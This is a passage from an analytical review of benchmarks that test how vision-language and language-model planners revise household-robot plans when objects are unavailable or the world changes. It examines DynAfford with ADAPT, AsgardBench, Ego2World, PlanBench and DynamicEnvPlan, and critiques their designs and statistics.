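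The normal episodes may use the shorter goal, since they follow the setup of earlier benchmarks and Chen and colleagues took some of them directly from ALFRED. They may instead use the longer goal, with a cloth that is clean from the start. A reader can check this roughly from the published scores. Chen and colleagues report the share of goal conditions that each agent met in the normal half, in the changed half and overall. The overall figure gives more weight to episodes with more conditions, so the three figures can be used to estimate the average number of conditions per episode. In familiar rooms, the average is about 3.4 for normal episodes and 3.7 for changed ones. In new rooms, it is about 3.0 and 3.8. Different chores in the two halves could explain some of this, but an added cleanliness condition in the changed episodes would produce the same pattern.

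The added condition is sensible because without it an agent could pass by shutting a dirty cloth in the drawer. But changed episodes then require more work as well as more attention, so the difference between the halves doesn't isolate reasoning about unavailable objects.

The normal episodes also do little to detect excessive caution. An agent that washes a clean cloth before putting it away still succeeds, because the cloth ends up clean and in the drawer. The unnecessary trip to the sink would lower only a secondary score, which gives less credit when an agent takes more steps than the demonstration.

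### How ADAPT handles a blocked action

Chen and colleagues also built a remedy, ADAPT, which they add to an existing agent. It checks an action just before the agent carries it out:

1. The agent proposes its next action, such as putting the cloth in the drawer. ADAPT steps in only if the action involves a type of object known to become unavailable, and it first checks whether that object is in view.
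2. A VLM receives three pictures: one of the object in a usable state, one of it in an unusable state, and the robot's current view. It compares them and judges whether the object is usable now.
3. If the object is usable, the agent carries on. If not, ADAPT stores the blocked action for later.
4. A language model receives the current observation, the problem, the blocked action and a list of possible actions, and chooses one that could resolve the problem. For an occupied microwave it should choose to wait and check again. For a dirty cloth it should choose to clean it, which may mean putting down whatever the robot is holding.
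5. Once the object is usable, the agent carries out the stored action and continues with its original plan.

The VLM is LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. Chen and colleagues trained it further on pictures from the benchmark's training episodes, each labeled with whether the object was available.

Storing the blocked action matters as much as recognizing the problem. In one episode, the agent has to heat an egg in an occupied microwave. Without ADAPT, it tries to open the door, fails, and then repeatedly turns right and left. The microwave becomes free, but the agent has no record of what it was trying to do and fails the task after 797 steps. With ADAPT, the agent waits, opens the door once the microwave is free, and finishes in 206 steps.

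### How often the agents succeeded

Chen and colleagues tested two types of agents. SayCan and LLM-Planner rely on language models and need few or no examples from the benchmark. FILM and CAPEAM, from 2021 and 2023, learned household tasks from demonstrations. The researchers added ADAPT only to these last two agents.

| Agent | Normal, familiar rooms | Normal, new rooms | Changed, familiar rooms | Changed, new rooms |
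|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 2.34% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LLM-Planner | 4.21% | 4.77% | 0.35% | 0.00% |
| FILM | 13.55% | 16.73% | 0.11% | 1.82% |
| FILM with ADAPT | 10.74% | 21.51% | 3.11% | 10.75% |
| CAPEAM | 37.85% | 37.05% | 2.19% | 1.41% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.31% | 38.24% | 4.03% | 3.65% |

CAPEAM completed more than a third of the normal episodes but only about one in fifty of the changed ones. This drop is the most informative result, because SayCan and LLM-Planner failed nearly every episode in both halves, and we can learn little from their scores about how they respond to a change. The agents also had different amounts of help. SayCan received correct information about which objects were visible, and CAPEAM received the correct subgoals, so CAPEAM's failures in normal episodes can't come from badly chosen subgoals.

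ADAPT improved both agents in changed episodes, but most attempts still failed. In new rooms, successes rose from 9 to 53 out of 493 for FILM and from 7 to 18 for CAPEAM.

These results provide little evidence about the planners of late 2026, because the newest model in the comparison is GPT-4o, which appears only as an alternative to LLaVA inside ADAPT. A newer VLM might recognize dirty plates far more reliably and might not need a separate procedure for waiting or washing.

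### Unexpected differences in the normal episodes

Chen and colleagues say that ADAPT is active only in changed episodes, and they describe the evaluation as a single deterministic run. If both are true, an agent should score the same in normal episodes with or without ADAPT, but the scores in the appendix differ. In new rooms, FILM completed 84 of the 502 normal episodes without ADAPT and 108 with it. In familiar rooms, it completed 29 of 214 without ADAPT and 23 with it. With ADAPT, CAPEAM completed one more normal episode in familiar rooms and six more in new ones.

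Chen and colleagues also describe a normal episode in which ADAPT caused a failure, so ADAPT must have been active in at least some normal episodes. The task was to cook a potato in the microwave. Only half of the microwave was in view, and the VLM classified it as not visible. The agent turned away, mistook a dishwasher for the microwave, waited for it to become available and then tried to open it. CAPEAM completed the same task without ADAPT.

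This matters for the most prominent result, in which FILM's success rate in new rooms rose from 9.34% to 16.18% over both halves, a relative improvement of 73.2%. Of the 68 additional successes, 24 came from normal episodes, where every object was available and ADAPT had no problem to resolve, so over a third of the improvement needs another explanation. A direct test would keep ADAPT switched on in every episode and count how often it delays an action the agent could have carried out immediately. A real robot needs such a test because nobody will tell it in advance which situations are unusual.

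### Why new rooms seem easier

CAPEAM succeeded in 19.39% of all episodes in new rooms but only 9.25% in familiar ones, although agents usually do worse in places they have not trained in. The success rate is lower in familiar rooms because more of the episodes there are changed, and changed episodes are much harder. In familiar rooms, 867 of the 1,081 episodes (80%) are changed, compared with 493 of the 995 (just under 50%) in new rooms.

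Within each half, CAPEAM did slightly worse in new rooms. If the new rooms had the same proportion of changed cases as the familiar ones, its overall score in them would be about 8.5%, a little below its score in familiar rooms.

For FILM, the mix of normal and changed cases explains only part of the difference. Its total was 9.34% in new rooms and 2.77% in familiar ones, and the same adjustment would lower the new-room total to about 4.8%. FILM did better in new rooms on both normal and changed cases, perhaps because the chores or room layouts there were easier. Test sets like this need separate scores for normal and changed cases, because the total depends heavily on how many of each the tester includes.

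### Whether perception is the main difficulty

To find out what limited ADAPT, Chen and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that read every object's true state from the simulator. On changed episodes in new rooms, the CAPEAM agent succeeded 6.15% of the time on its own, 27.69% with ADAPT, and 46.15% with the rule. The researchers conclude that the main challenge is recognizing object states from pictures, rather than planning.

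Replacing ADAPT with the rule adds 18.5 percentage points, probably in large part because the agent has better knowledge of object states. But even with perfect knowledge of those states, the agent failed in 53.85% of the episodes, so misperceiving whether an object is available can't explain those failures.

Poor planning doesn't necessarily explain the failures that remain either. CAPEAM fails in more than 60% of normal episodes, where every object is ready for use, so many of the remaining failures may come from ordinary trouble finding objects or moving around. CAPEAM's score on these same episodes without the change is missing. If it were also about 46%, the rule would have removed nearly all the harm from the change, and the paper's case would be much stronger.

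The rule also differs from ADAPT in two ways. It uses the true object states, and it does not use a language model to choose its response. A cleaner experiment would give ADAPT the true object states and still use the language model to choose the response. Any remaining difference in results would then come from that choice.

The sample size is another reason for caution. The three percentages match 4, 18 and 30 successes out of 65 episodes, and none matches a whole number of successes out of the full set of 493. On the full set, ADAPT raised CAPEAM's success rate only from 1.41% to 3.65%. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. The smaller set may contain easier cases or ones that suit ADAPT particularly well.

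Other results from the same benchmark do suggest that perception matters. When the researchers replaced the specially trained LLaVA with GPT-4o and changed nothing else in ADAPT, nearly all the benefit in changed episodes disappeared. CAPEAM then had 21 successes in familiar rooms and 7 in new ones, compared with 35 and 18 with the trained LLaVA and 19 and 7 without ADAPT. The trained LLaVA judged availability correctly only 75.39% of the time overall, although it reached 95.62% for microwaves, which are large and easy to see. Without the reference pictures, success on the smaller set of episodes fell to 6.15%, the same as for the plain agent.

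*STATUS Bench* (2025) also found that many open-weight VLMs, before further training, did no better than chance on a combined measure of whether they recognize object states consistently. By contrast, *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that giving agents correct information about what was in view did not significantly improve their performance, while help with planning and navigation did in tasks that involved exploring and handling objects. These findings are compatible if current models can usually identify a plate but often can't judge whether it is clean. Testers should therefore measure object-state recognition separately from object recognition.

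### Revealing the condition after a wrong plan

A tester can also hide a condition and reveal it only when the planner breaks it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this with 307 text-based household tasks. For example, if a planner proposes to iron the wrinkles out of a suit, the test may reveal that the home has no iron. The planner's new plan may then break another hidden condition, such as one based on the owner's worry about tools that produce high heat. At the middle difficulty level, tasks have an average of about 20 conditions on the available tools and 22 on the owner's preferences.

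The best of ten models, GPT-5, succeeded in 67.75% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in only 34.53%, although in 91.21% of tasks it eventually found a plan that met every condition. The language models used as judges rated many of those plans as not working well enough. Forgetting the conditions seems to have been a minor cause of failure. When Liu and colleagues repeated all the revealed conditions at every turn, accuracy rose by less than three points for three of the four models they tried.

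This design separates revising a plan from recognizing an object's state. The planner receives feedback in words about what is wrong with its plan, so it doesn't have to discover that the iron is missing. A robot in a kitchen usually has to work out the problem from what it observes, such as a microwave door that doesn't open or a plate that is still dirty in the next camera image.

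## Testing whether the planner revises its plan from what it sees

AsgardBench, by Tupini and colleagues, gives the planner little more than images to work from. In the standard version, the planner isn't told that a plate is dirty or why an action failed, so it has to work this out from the images and revise its plan as it goes.

### What the test removes and what it keeps

The simulator moves the agent to each object the planner names, so the agent never has to search. The simulator also chooses the container. If the planner asks to put a bowl in a cabinet and the first one is full, the simulator tries the others until one has room. Tupini and colleagues also removed the pepper shaker, which looks almost the same as the salt shaker, and nudged slices of bread and lettuce apart because models often couldn't tell whether the food had been cut.

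The planner still has to put its actions in the right order and satisfy their preconditions. The agent can hold only one item at a time, and to wash a mug it needs the mug in the sink, the tap running and a sponge in its hand. The prompt lists these rules and says that the agent must wash dirty dishes before using them or putting them away. The planner in AsgardBench therefore only has to detect the dirt and apply that rule, whereas in DynAfford it had to infer, without a stated rule, that a dirty cloth shouldn't go in a drawer.

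The test set has 108 instances of 12 task types, and 102 of them take place in kitchens. In 27 instances, the largest group, the agent has to slice a piece of food and put it in a dish. Others involve frying an egg, making toast, putting dishes away or setting a table. Dishes may start clean or dirty, a mug may already contain coffee, and the sink may be full of other things. The project page by Tupini and colleagues shows 92 different plans for one instruction to prepare coffee. To ensure that every instance had a solution, the researchers kept only those that a program with perfect knowledge of the scene could complete.

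### One turn, and two revisions of the mug task

At each turn, the model receives a picture from before its last action and one from after. It also receives its previous plan, its own notes and a list of its past actions, each marked as a success or a failure. It then describes what it sees and what it is holding, judges whether the last action worked, and rewrites the rest of its plan.

In the coffee-mug task, the plan changes when the agent finds that the mug is dirty, and again when it finds a wine bottle and a potato in the sink. The first revision only adds a wash before the coffee. The second is harder because the tap won't turn on while food or other clutter is in the sink, and the agent can't pick up the bottle while holding the mug. The model therefore has to put down the mug, clear the sink, and remember to come back for the mug.

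The prompt includes instructions not to follow the old plan blindly and to list whether objects are clean or dirty. It also describes the case of an object that the model assumed was clean but that looks dirty in the current picture, and one of its three worked examples is a nearly identical mug task. A high score therefore shows that a model can spot a dirty mug when told to check for dirt, but it is weaker evidence that the model would do so without a reminder.

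### When a run ends

A run succeeds as soon as every goal is met. In kitchen tasks, the goals include turning off the tap and appliances and closing the refrigerator and microwave. A run fails if the agent attempts ten impossible actions in a row or repeats the same action or sequence of actions more than eight times.

The number of steps is also limited. The soft limit is 1.5 times the length of the known solution, with a minimum of 15 steps, and the hard limit is twice its length, with a minimum of 20. If the known solution takes 30 steps, the agent has 45 steps and can continue up to 60 as long as it keeps completing new subgoals or handling objects it hasn't used in the last ten steps. These limits give the agent time to recover from a mistake without letting it wander indefinitely.

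The simulator checks the goals after every action, so the model never has to signal that it has finished, and the test can't show whether it would have stopped too early. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 870 simulated household tasks in which the agent did have to signal that it was done. Stopping too early accounted for 30% to 55% of failures, depending on the model.

### Success with and without pictures

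Tupini and colleagues tested nine VLMs with the pictures and again without them. In both conditions, the models learned whether each action had succeeded.

| Model | With pictures | Without pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 36.1% | 40.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 35.2% | 37.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | 25.0% | 46.3 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 21.9% | 46.9 points |
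| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 13.9% | 18.5 points |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6% | 8.3% | 22.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 4.2% | 19.2 points |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4% | 7.9% | −0.5 points |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8% | 6.7% | −0.9 points |

Seven of the nine models scored more than twice as high with pictures as without. The other two failed nearly every task with or without them. Each task is worth about 0.9 points, so small differences in score mean little. GPT-5.2 also had only one run, because of its cost.

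The four best models completed more than two thirds of the tasks, a much better result than any in ActPlan-1K or DynAfford. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result shows that by early 2026 some general-purpose models could often revise a household plan from pictures, at least when they were given the rules and didn't have to search for anything.

Newer models still have trouble when they get less help. Wei and colleagues had the agent explore several rooms without any signal that an action had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra completed 42.1% of the tasks, compared with 95.4% for people. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Claude models available in December 2026, which nearly always behaved well in written scenarios but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in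 the same situations. The researchers designed those scenarios to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often the models would fail this way in ordinary use.

### How much the feedback gives away

AsgardBench has three levels of feedback. Suppose the agent tries to clean a mug that isn't in the sink. With no feedback, the record shows only that the agent tried. With simple feedback, the standard setting, the record adds the word "Failure". With detailed feedback, the record also includes an explanation that the mug must be in the sink.

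The detailed message tells the planner what to do next. A planner that can't see the kitchen can attempt an action, read which precondition is missing, fix it and try again. Tupini and colleagues tested six of the models at all three levels, with these success rates:

| Model | Pictures, no feedback | Pictures, simple | Pictures, detailed | No pictures, no feedback | No pictures, simple | No pictures, detailed |
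|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 66.4% | 14.2% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 8.3% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1% | 30.6% | 36.1% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 23.4% | 41.2% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.2% | 7.4% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 16.9% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.2% | 5.8% | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 9.5% |

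Qwen3-VL did better with detailed messages and no pictures (38.3%) than with pictures and simple feedback (32.4%). If a tester had run only the version with detailed messages, Qwen3-VL would have seemed to be adapting to what it saw in the kitchen, even though it could do just as well without pictures. Tupini and colleagues write in their summary for a general audience that detailed failure information can mask the real problem.

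Detailed messages don't help every model, although the researchers say they do. Kimi-K2.5's score fell slightly when it had pictures. A stronger model may already work out most of what the message contains. Outside household tasks, *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) also found that more detail doesn't reliably help. Models that had failed a planning puzzle solved 36.1% of the puzzles when told only that a plan was wrong, 35.4% when told the type and location of the error, and 39.6% when shown three pictures of what had happened. With five fresh attempts and no feedback, they solved 36.5%. The pictures did help models correct the immediate fault, which they did in 175 of 417 first revisions, but 132 of those revised plans then failed somewhere else.

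Even the single word "Failure" is a substantial hint. Kimi-K2.5 lost 13.6 points without it, because some outcomes are hard to see. For example, a toaster in AI2-THOR looks almost the same on and off. When Wei and colleagues told models whether their last action had worked, success rose by 6.8 to 12.4 points, at least three times the gain from telling them the true states of the objects in view. A real robot may not receive a reliable success signal, so testers should test planners without one.

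### How the failures look

The nine models usually failed by choosing an action that was valid in form but impossible at that moment. None named an action that didn't exist, and almost none named an unknown object or gave an unreadable answer. Weaker models often tried to pick up one object while holding another. They also tended to fall into short loops or reach ten failures in a row, while stronger models more often ran out of steps.

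A log published by Tupini and colleagues shows a planner trying to drink from a mug five times without having made any coffee. It fails twice, goes to the sink, and fails three more times. It then recovers by putting down the mug, moving an egg and a salt shaker to the counter, and washing the mug. The stopping rules left it enough attempts to do this. With a limit of three failures, the run would have ended earlier and the planner would have seemed unable to recover.

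Some errors begin with a misread picture. GPT-4o mistook a reflection for flames and described the pan as being on fire. GPT-5.2 mistook something green at the bottom of a picture for a stool it was holding. After an error like this, a planner may try to put down the stool before picking up the plate, which would be reasonable if it were holding one.

Held objects are especially confusing because AI2-THOR shows them floating at the bottom of the picture, where they can look as if they are resting on a table. To show that an object was being held, the researchers drew a translucent hand over it. When they replaced the hand with a prompt explanation that held objects float, all six models did worse. GLM-4.6V fell from 30.6% to 15.7%, and Kimi-K2.5 from 68.8% to 61.4%. One model's output described its hands as empty and the mug it was holding as being on the dining table.

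This is partly a problem with the simulator. A real robot's gripper can usually detect whether it is holding something, so a planner that loses track of a floating mug in AI2-THOR might do better in a real kitchen.

A planner also has to remember what it can no longer see. If it notices a dirty plate and then turns away to get a sponge, the plate may disappear from both pictures. The written notes are meant to preserve such facts. Removing them lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by 7.7 points and those of Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V by 2.8 each, but GPT-4o gained 6.5 points and the two weakest models also improved. Perhaps weaker models write down mistakes and then rely on them, although the researchers thought the notes they read were good. The models still had their previous plan and action history, so the experiment measures only the value of adding notes to these other forms of memory.

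The evidence on the previous picture is also mixed. Four of the eight models did worse without it, including Kimi-K2.5, which fell from 68.8% to 64.8%, and the other four did better. Claude Opus 4.5's gain of 1.3 points is too small to matter, but Gemini 3 Pro rose from 72.5% to 78.7%, or about seven tasks. Tupini and colleagues nevertheless say that removing the previous picture consistently hurt performance, and speculate that models compare it with the current one to see what their last action did. The strongest models may not need the previous picture, and it may distract some of them.

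### Whether a memorised procedure could succeed

The AsgardBench results support the claim that models need pictures to do well, but not Tupini and colleagues' stronger conclusion that success "cannot be achieved through memorized action templates or static plans". Claude Opus 4.5 completed 39 of the 108 tasks without pictures.

A planner can succeed without visual input in several ways. In some instances, the dishes are clean and the usual procedure works. Six others only require the agent to clean a mirror or turn on a television, and the objects' positions vary but their states don't. In the remaining tasks, a planner can infer an object's state from failed actions. The rules don't allow food on a dirty plate, so if the agent tries to put toast on a plate and fails, the plate may well be dirty.

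As in DynAfford, a planner could also wash everything as a precaution, because the goals don't penalize washing a clean dish. If the known solution for a clean plate takes 20 steps and an unnecessary wash takes ten, the planner would finish in 30 steps, which is within the soft limit. This planner too would be following a memorised procedure, but it would get the same score as one that had looked at the plate.

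The full sink is a better test because washing everything doesn't solve it. If the tap fails to turn on, a planner given no pictures might guess that something is blocking it, but it would still have to guess which of about 40 kinds of object to remove.

The 39 successes don't show that the model relied on memorised procedures either, since it could still revise its plan after each failure. The scores without pictures or feedback better measure what a fixed procedure can achieve. The best of these was Kimi-K2.5's 14.2%, but the three strongest models weren't tested on that version. In the stricter tests by Wei and colleagues, no model completed more than 7.4% of tasks with black pictures, although the strongest still carried out 41.5% of the steps in the reference solutions. It could get much of the usual procedure right without seeing the room, but rarely enough to complete the task.

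Tupini and colleagues report one success rate for all 108 instances, with no separate scores for clean and dirty dishes, so a reader can't tell how much worse a model did when the usual plan was wrong.

### Old facts and new events

In AsgardBench, the mug was dirty and the wine bottle was in the sink before the agent started. Both revisions therefore correct assumptions that were wrong from the start. Nothing in the kitchen changes unless the agent changes it, so the test doesn't show how the planner responds when someone puts a potato in a sink it has already correctly seen to be empty.

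To discover an existing problem, the planner has to check an assumption at least once, but to notice a new event it has to recheck something it already knows, which takes time and usually turns out to be unnecessary. Wei and colleagues include both cases, distinguishing problems present at the start from disturbances introduced later, such as a container closing again.

### When the planner's beliefs go out of date

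A planner can also lose track of changes it made itself. *Ego2World* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in simulated kitchens built from annotated videos of people cooking, where written rules determine what each action does. The simulator records the true state of the kitchen, and the agent keeps its own record of what it has seen and done, so the two can be compared.

In one session, the agent had recorded that the kettle was in an upper cabinet. It took the kettle to the sink and filled it. When it was time to put the kettle on the stove, the agent relied on the old entry and tried to take the kettle out of the cabinet again, even though it had a newer record with the right location. The action failed, but the error message gave the kettle's location, so the agent went to the sink and continued. This detail made recovery easy, because with only the word "Failure", the agent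 would have had to work out which of its beliefs was wrong.

It is harder to say how often outdated beliefs cause a task to fail. In the May 2026 version of the paper, an agent that planned once and never revised completed 40 of 92 tasks, and one that received feedback but kept no lasting record completed 59 (64.1%). Cheng and colleagues compare these results with 89.4% for an agent with a lasting record, but that figure matches 42 successes in a smaller set of 47 tasks. A similar agent with no lasting record and no access to pictures completed 44 of those 47 tasks, so the apparent advantage of a lasting record may come from the choice of tasks.

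The October version has a better comparison. Cheng and colleagues ran one model on 51 tasks twice, once letting it keep its record and once clearing the record after each small group of actions. Keeping the record raised the share of valid actions by 4.15 percentage points and saved the agent from looking around again, cutting requests for pictures by about 90%. The researchers detected no improvement in task completion, so it is still uncertain whether the record helped the agent finish the job.

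Ego2World also gives the agent written descriptions of changes, alongside an old picture of the part of the kitchen that changed. It can therefore test whether an agent uses new information, but not whether the agent would have detected the change visually. One way to measure that is to question the planner during the task and compare its answers with the simulator's record. Wei and colleagues did this with questions about object states, the results of recent actions and the remaining work. Depending on the model and simulator, planners answered 38.6% to 67.8% of the questions correctly, compared with about 97% for people.

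## Disrupting a task while it is under way

To learn how a planner responds to a new event, a tester has to cause one after the task has begun. If the event always comes at step five, one planner may already be washing the mug while another is still looking for it, so they face different problems. A better test ties the event to the robot's progress, for example by closing a cabinet the first time the robot walks away from it. As with other changed cases, the tester also needs a run of the same task without the event.

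### Describing the event in words

The simplest method needs no simulator, only a text that describes a task, a plan and an interruption. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, used it for one of their eight kinds of planning problem. Their main results concern Blocksworld, a toy world in which a single hand stacks colored blocks on a table. The prompt gives the rules, a worked example and a new problem. In the worked example, the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one:

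| Part of the example | Contents |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Take the blue block off the orange block, put it down, pick up the orange block, stack it on the blue block |
| Event after the third step | The orange block is on the red block and the hand is empty |
| New plan | Take the orange block off the red block, stack it on the blue block |

The prompt describes the event by listing the facts that "unexpectedly became true" after a certain step and those that became false. The model then receives a second problem with its own plan and event, and must write a new plan. A program checks whether that plan reaches the goal from the changed state.

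Another program creates the events. It carries out a random part of the original plan, stops while the hand is holding a block, and moves that block onto a free one. This makes it easy to produce hundreds of cases, but some of them don't disrupt the task. In one test problem that Valmeekam and colleagues print in full, the goal is to put the orange block on the red one, and the event puts it there. Only two blocks were free, so the event had an even chance of achieving the goal. GPT-4 correctly answered that no further actions were needed.

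Their printed example from Logistics, a second toy world with trucks and airplanes, has a different weakness. A package disappears from an airplane and reappears at the airport where it started. In both the worked example and the test problem that follows it, the right response is to restart the original plan, so a model could pass by copying that plan.

GPT-4 solved 289 of the 600 Blocksworld replanning problems, and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 40. GPT-4 did better at replanning than at writing a plan from scratch, where it solved 206. Replanning may have been easier because the steps already carried out had achieved part of the goal or, occasionally, because the unexpected event had achieved the rest.

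Models have since largely mastered writing Blocksworld plans from scratch. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 problems in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four other PlanBench problem sets in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used newly created tasks and found that the latest models' results overturn the earlier conclusion that language models can't plan reliably. Such models can probably also handle a misplaced block when the prompt gives its location.

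The recent scores on replanning itself come from much smaller models. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, generated 80 new Blocksworld replanning problems with five or six blocks. Qwen3-14B solved one of the 80 when it answered directly and 30 when it reasoned first. Most of its direct answers had the right form, so formatting mistakes don't explain the difference.

Salas then trained the model on 24 correct plans that it had produced while reasoning. The trained model solved 57 of the 80 problems without reasoning first. Eight repetitions of the training each gave between 45 and 70 correct plans. The initial score of one in 80 is therefore a poor measure of what the model can learn to do, and testers should always report whether a model reasoned before it answered.

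### Changing the world or spoiling an action

Nobody announces the event when a cupboard door swings shut in a real kitchen. Yuan and colleagues built DynamicEnvPlan to create such events in the household simulator OmniGibson while the robot is working. Yuan and colleagues distinguish changes to the world from changes to the outcome of an action:

| Kind of change | What happens | Simplest response | In the standard test |
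|---|---|---|---|
| World | A door or container opens or closes | Open or close it again | Yes |
| World | An appliance turns on or off | Switch it back | Yes |
| World | An object moves | Find it and go there | No |
| Action | The action fails | Try again | Yes |
| Action | The robot ends up in the wrong place | Walk there again | No |
| Action | A placed object doesn't stay in place | Pick it up and place it again | No |

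A language model called the perturber chooses each disruption. Its instructions require one that matters to the task, could plausibly happen and leaves the robot a way to recover. In the standard test, it aims for two disruptions per run, with at most one change to the world and at most one spoiled action. If no suitable disruption is available, the perturber does nothing.

The three disruptions in the standard test are mild. The robot has to reopen a door, press a switch or repeat an action, and the rest of its plan still works. In tasks that the trained planner completed both with and without disruptions, the disruptions added an average of 1.4 actions to the shortest tasks and 2.0 to the others. None of them requires the planner to leave something out or find a substitute, as the burnt cookies and the dry tap do.

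The planner may not need its camera to detect the change. Its prompt describes a map of the objects' layout and rough state, and a list of the current relations between them. If the map shows that the cabinet is closed, the planner can respond correctly without recognizing a closed door in the picture. AsgardBench is stricter in this respect.

The perturber also makes planners harder to compare. It takes each planner's latest action and history into account, so two planners can face different disruptions in the same task. A fixed rule, such as closing the refrigerator as soon as the robot has taken out the food, would give every planner that reaches that step the same disruption.

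### Turning disruptions into training examples

Yuan and colleagues built the system mainly to train planners. Most collections of robot demonstrations show tasks going well, so a planner trained on them rarely learns what to do after something goes wrong. DynamicEnvPlan combines the perturber with a generator, which proposes actions, and a corrector, which checks them. Suppose the robot needs a sponge from a cabinet that it has already opened:

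1. The perturber closes the cabinet.
2. The generator, which runs on GPT-5.4, looks at the camera view, the map and the log of recent steps. It proposes taking the sponge and gives a reason.
3. The corrector can read the true state of the simulator, so it knows that the cabinet is closed. It replaces the proposal with opening the cabinet and writes a new reason.
4. The simulator carries out the corrected action, and the system stores it together with what the generator could observe.

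The corrector can step in before an action, as here, or after one has failed. If a proposal is sensible, the corrector approves it and the system stores it unchanged.

The trained planner will not have access to the simulator's true state, so the corrector must write its reasons as if they came only from the pictures, the history and common sense. This keeps explicit mentions of hidden information out of the training text. But if the corrector's reasons mention a closed door that was outside the camera's view, the planner may learn to report closed doors without evidence. Yuan and colleagues filtered the examples to reduce such leaks.

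DynaPlanner is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B Thinking, a small open VLM, trained on these examples. In the first stage, it learns the list of actions, the format of the map and log, and the usual course of household tasks. In the second stage, the partly trained model acts while the perturber interferes and the corrector steps in, then learns from the successful runs. Both stages together took 21 minutes on two graphics cards.

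The corrector stepped in about once per run in the first stage and five times in the second. In the second stage, 39% of its corrections dealt with actions that were impossible at that moment, and 38% with attempts to stop before the task was complete. The planner therefore gets substantial practice at finishing tasks as well as responding to disruptions.

### Success on 21 test tasks

The full collection has 104 combinations of a task and a place, such as cleaning tennis balls in a grocery store. Yuan and colleagues used 73 for training, 10 for validation (checks during development) and 21 for the final test. They switched off the corrector for the evaluation but left the perturber on.

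| Planner | Validation successes, out of 10 | Test successes, out of 21 | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0 | 7 | 33.3% |
| After the first stage | 4 | 10 | 47.6% |
| DynaPlanner, after both stages | 6 | 16 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 14 | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 16 | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5 | 9 | 42.9% |

The counts assume one run of each combination. Yuan and colleagues don't state the number of runs, but their results by task length support this assumption. DynaPlanner succeeded in 76.9% of 13 short tasks, 75% of four medium tasks and 75% of four long tasks, which matches 10, 3 and 3 successes.

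With only 21 tasks, these percentages are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 17% to 55% for the untrained model and 55% to 89% for DynaPlanner. Training very probably helped, but the improvement could be much smaller or larger than 43 points. DynaPlanner, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded on 22, 23 and 21 of the 31 validation and test tasks, which is too close to show which is best.

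DynaPlanner has 4 billion parameters, so it is still impressive that it performed about as well as two leading models of early 2026, one of which had generated its training examples. However, DynaPlanner was trained in this simulator, while the two larger models had to rely on the prompt.

DynaPlanner's advantage looks much larger on a second measure, recovery, which is the share of invalid actions after which the planner soon made progress again and eventually completed the task. DynaPlanner scored 69%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36%, and GPT-5.4 scored 33%. But ten invalid actions in one failed task count as ten failures to recover, so a few bad runs can lower the score. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 scored so much lower than DynaPlanner despite completing the same number of tasks.

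A better-controlled experiment suggests that the corrector produced most of the gain. Yuan and colleagues took the model from the end of the first stage and trained it further in three ways, with the same amount of data each time. The success rate was 33% with undisturbed examples, 43% with disrupted examples but no corrector, and 76% with disrupted examples and the corrector. If each task was again run once, the disruptions added two successes and the corrector another seven. A planner apparently needs training examples that show a good response to a disruption as well as the disruption itself.

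The same training raised the success rate of a larger VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, from 52% to 85%. It did not improve Qwen3-8B, a language model without vision, which completed three of the 21 tasks after each stage.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Yuan and colleagues also divided the validation and test combinations by what had appeared in the planner's training. The group sizes below are calculated from their percentages.

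| Task | Place | Untrained | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Familiar | New | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| New | Familiar | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| New | New | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The first stage helped greatly with familiar tasks but not with new ones, which is consistent with the planner having learned particular procedures. The second stage helped mostly with new tasks. Practice at recovery may carry over between chores, since reopening a door is much the same in cooking and cleaning. The last row covers only three tasks in a new place, so its result is anecdotal.

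In 13 of the 21 test tasks, the reference plan has only two or three actions, including a final one that declares the task finished. All seven of the untrained model's successes were among these short tasks, while DynaPlanner also completed six of the eight longer ones.

Yuan and colleagues omit the most useful comparison, which is each planner's success rate on the same tasks without disruptions. A planner that completes 33% of disrupted tasks may be bad at recovering, or it may be unable to do the remaining tasks even without disruptions. The untrained model failed every task longer than three actions, so inability to do the tasks is probably part of the explanation.

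### When to replan

DynaPlanner chooses one action at a time, so it reconsiders after every step even if nothing has happened. This is safe but slow. The robot could instead keep its plan until an action fails or it observes something that conflicts with the plan.

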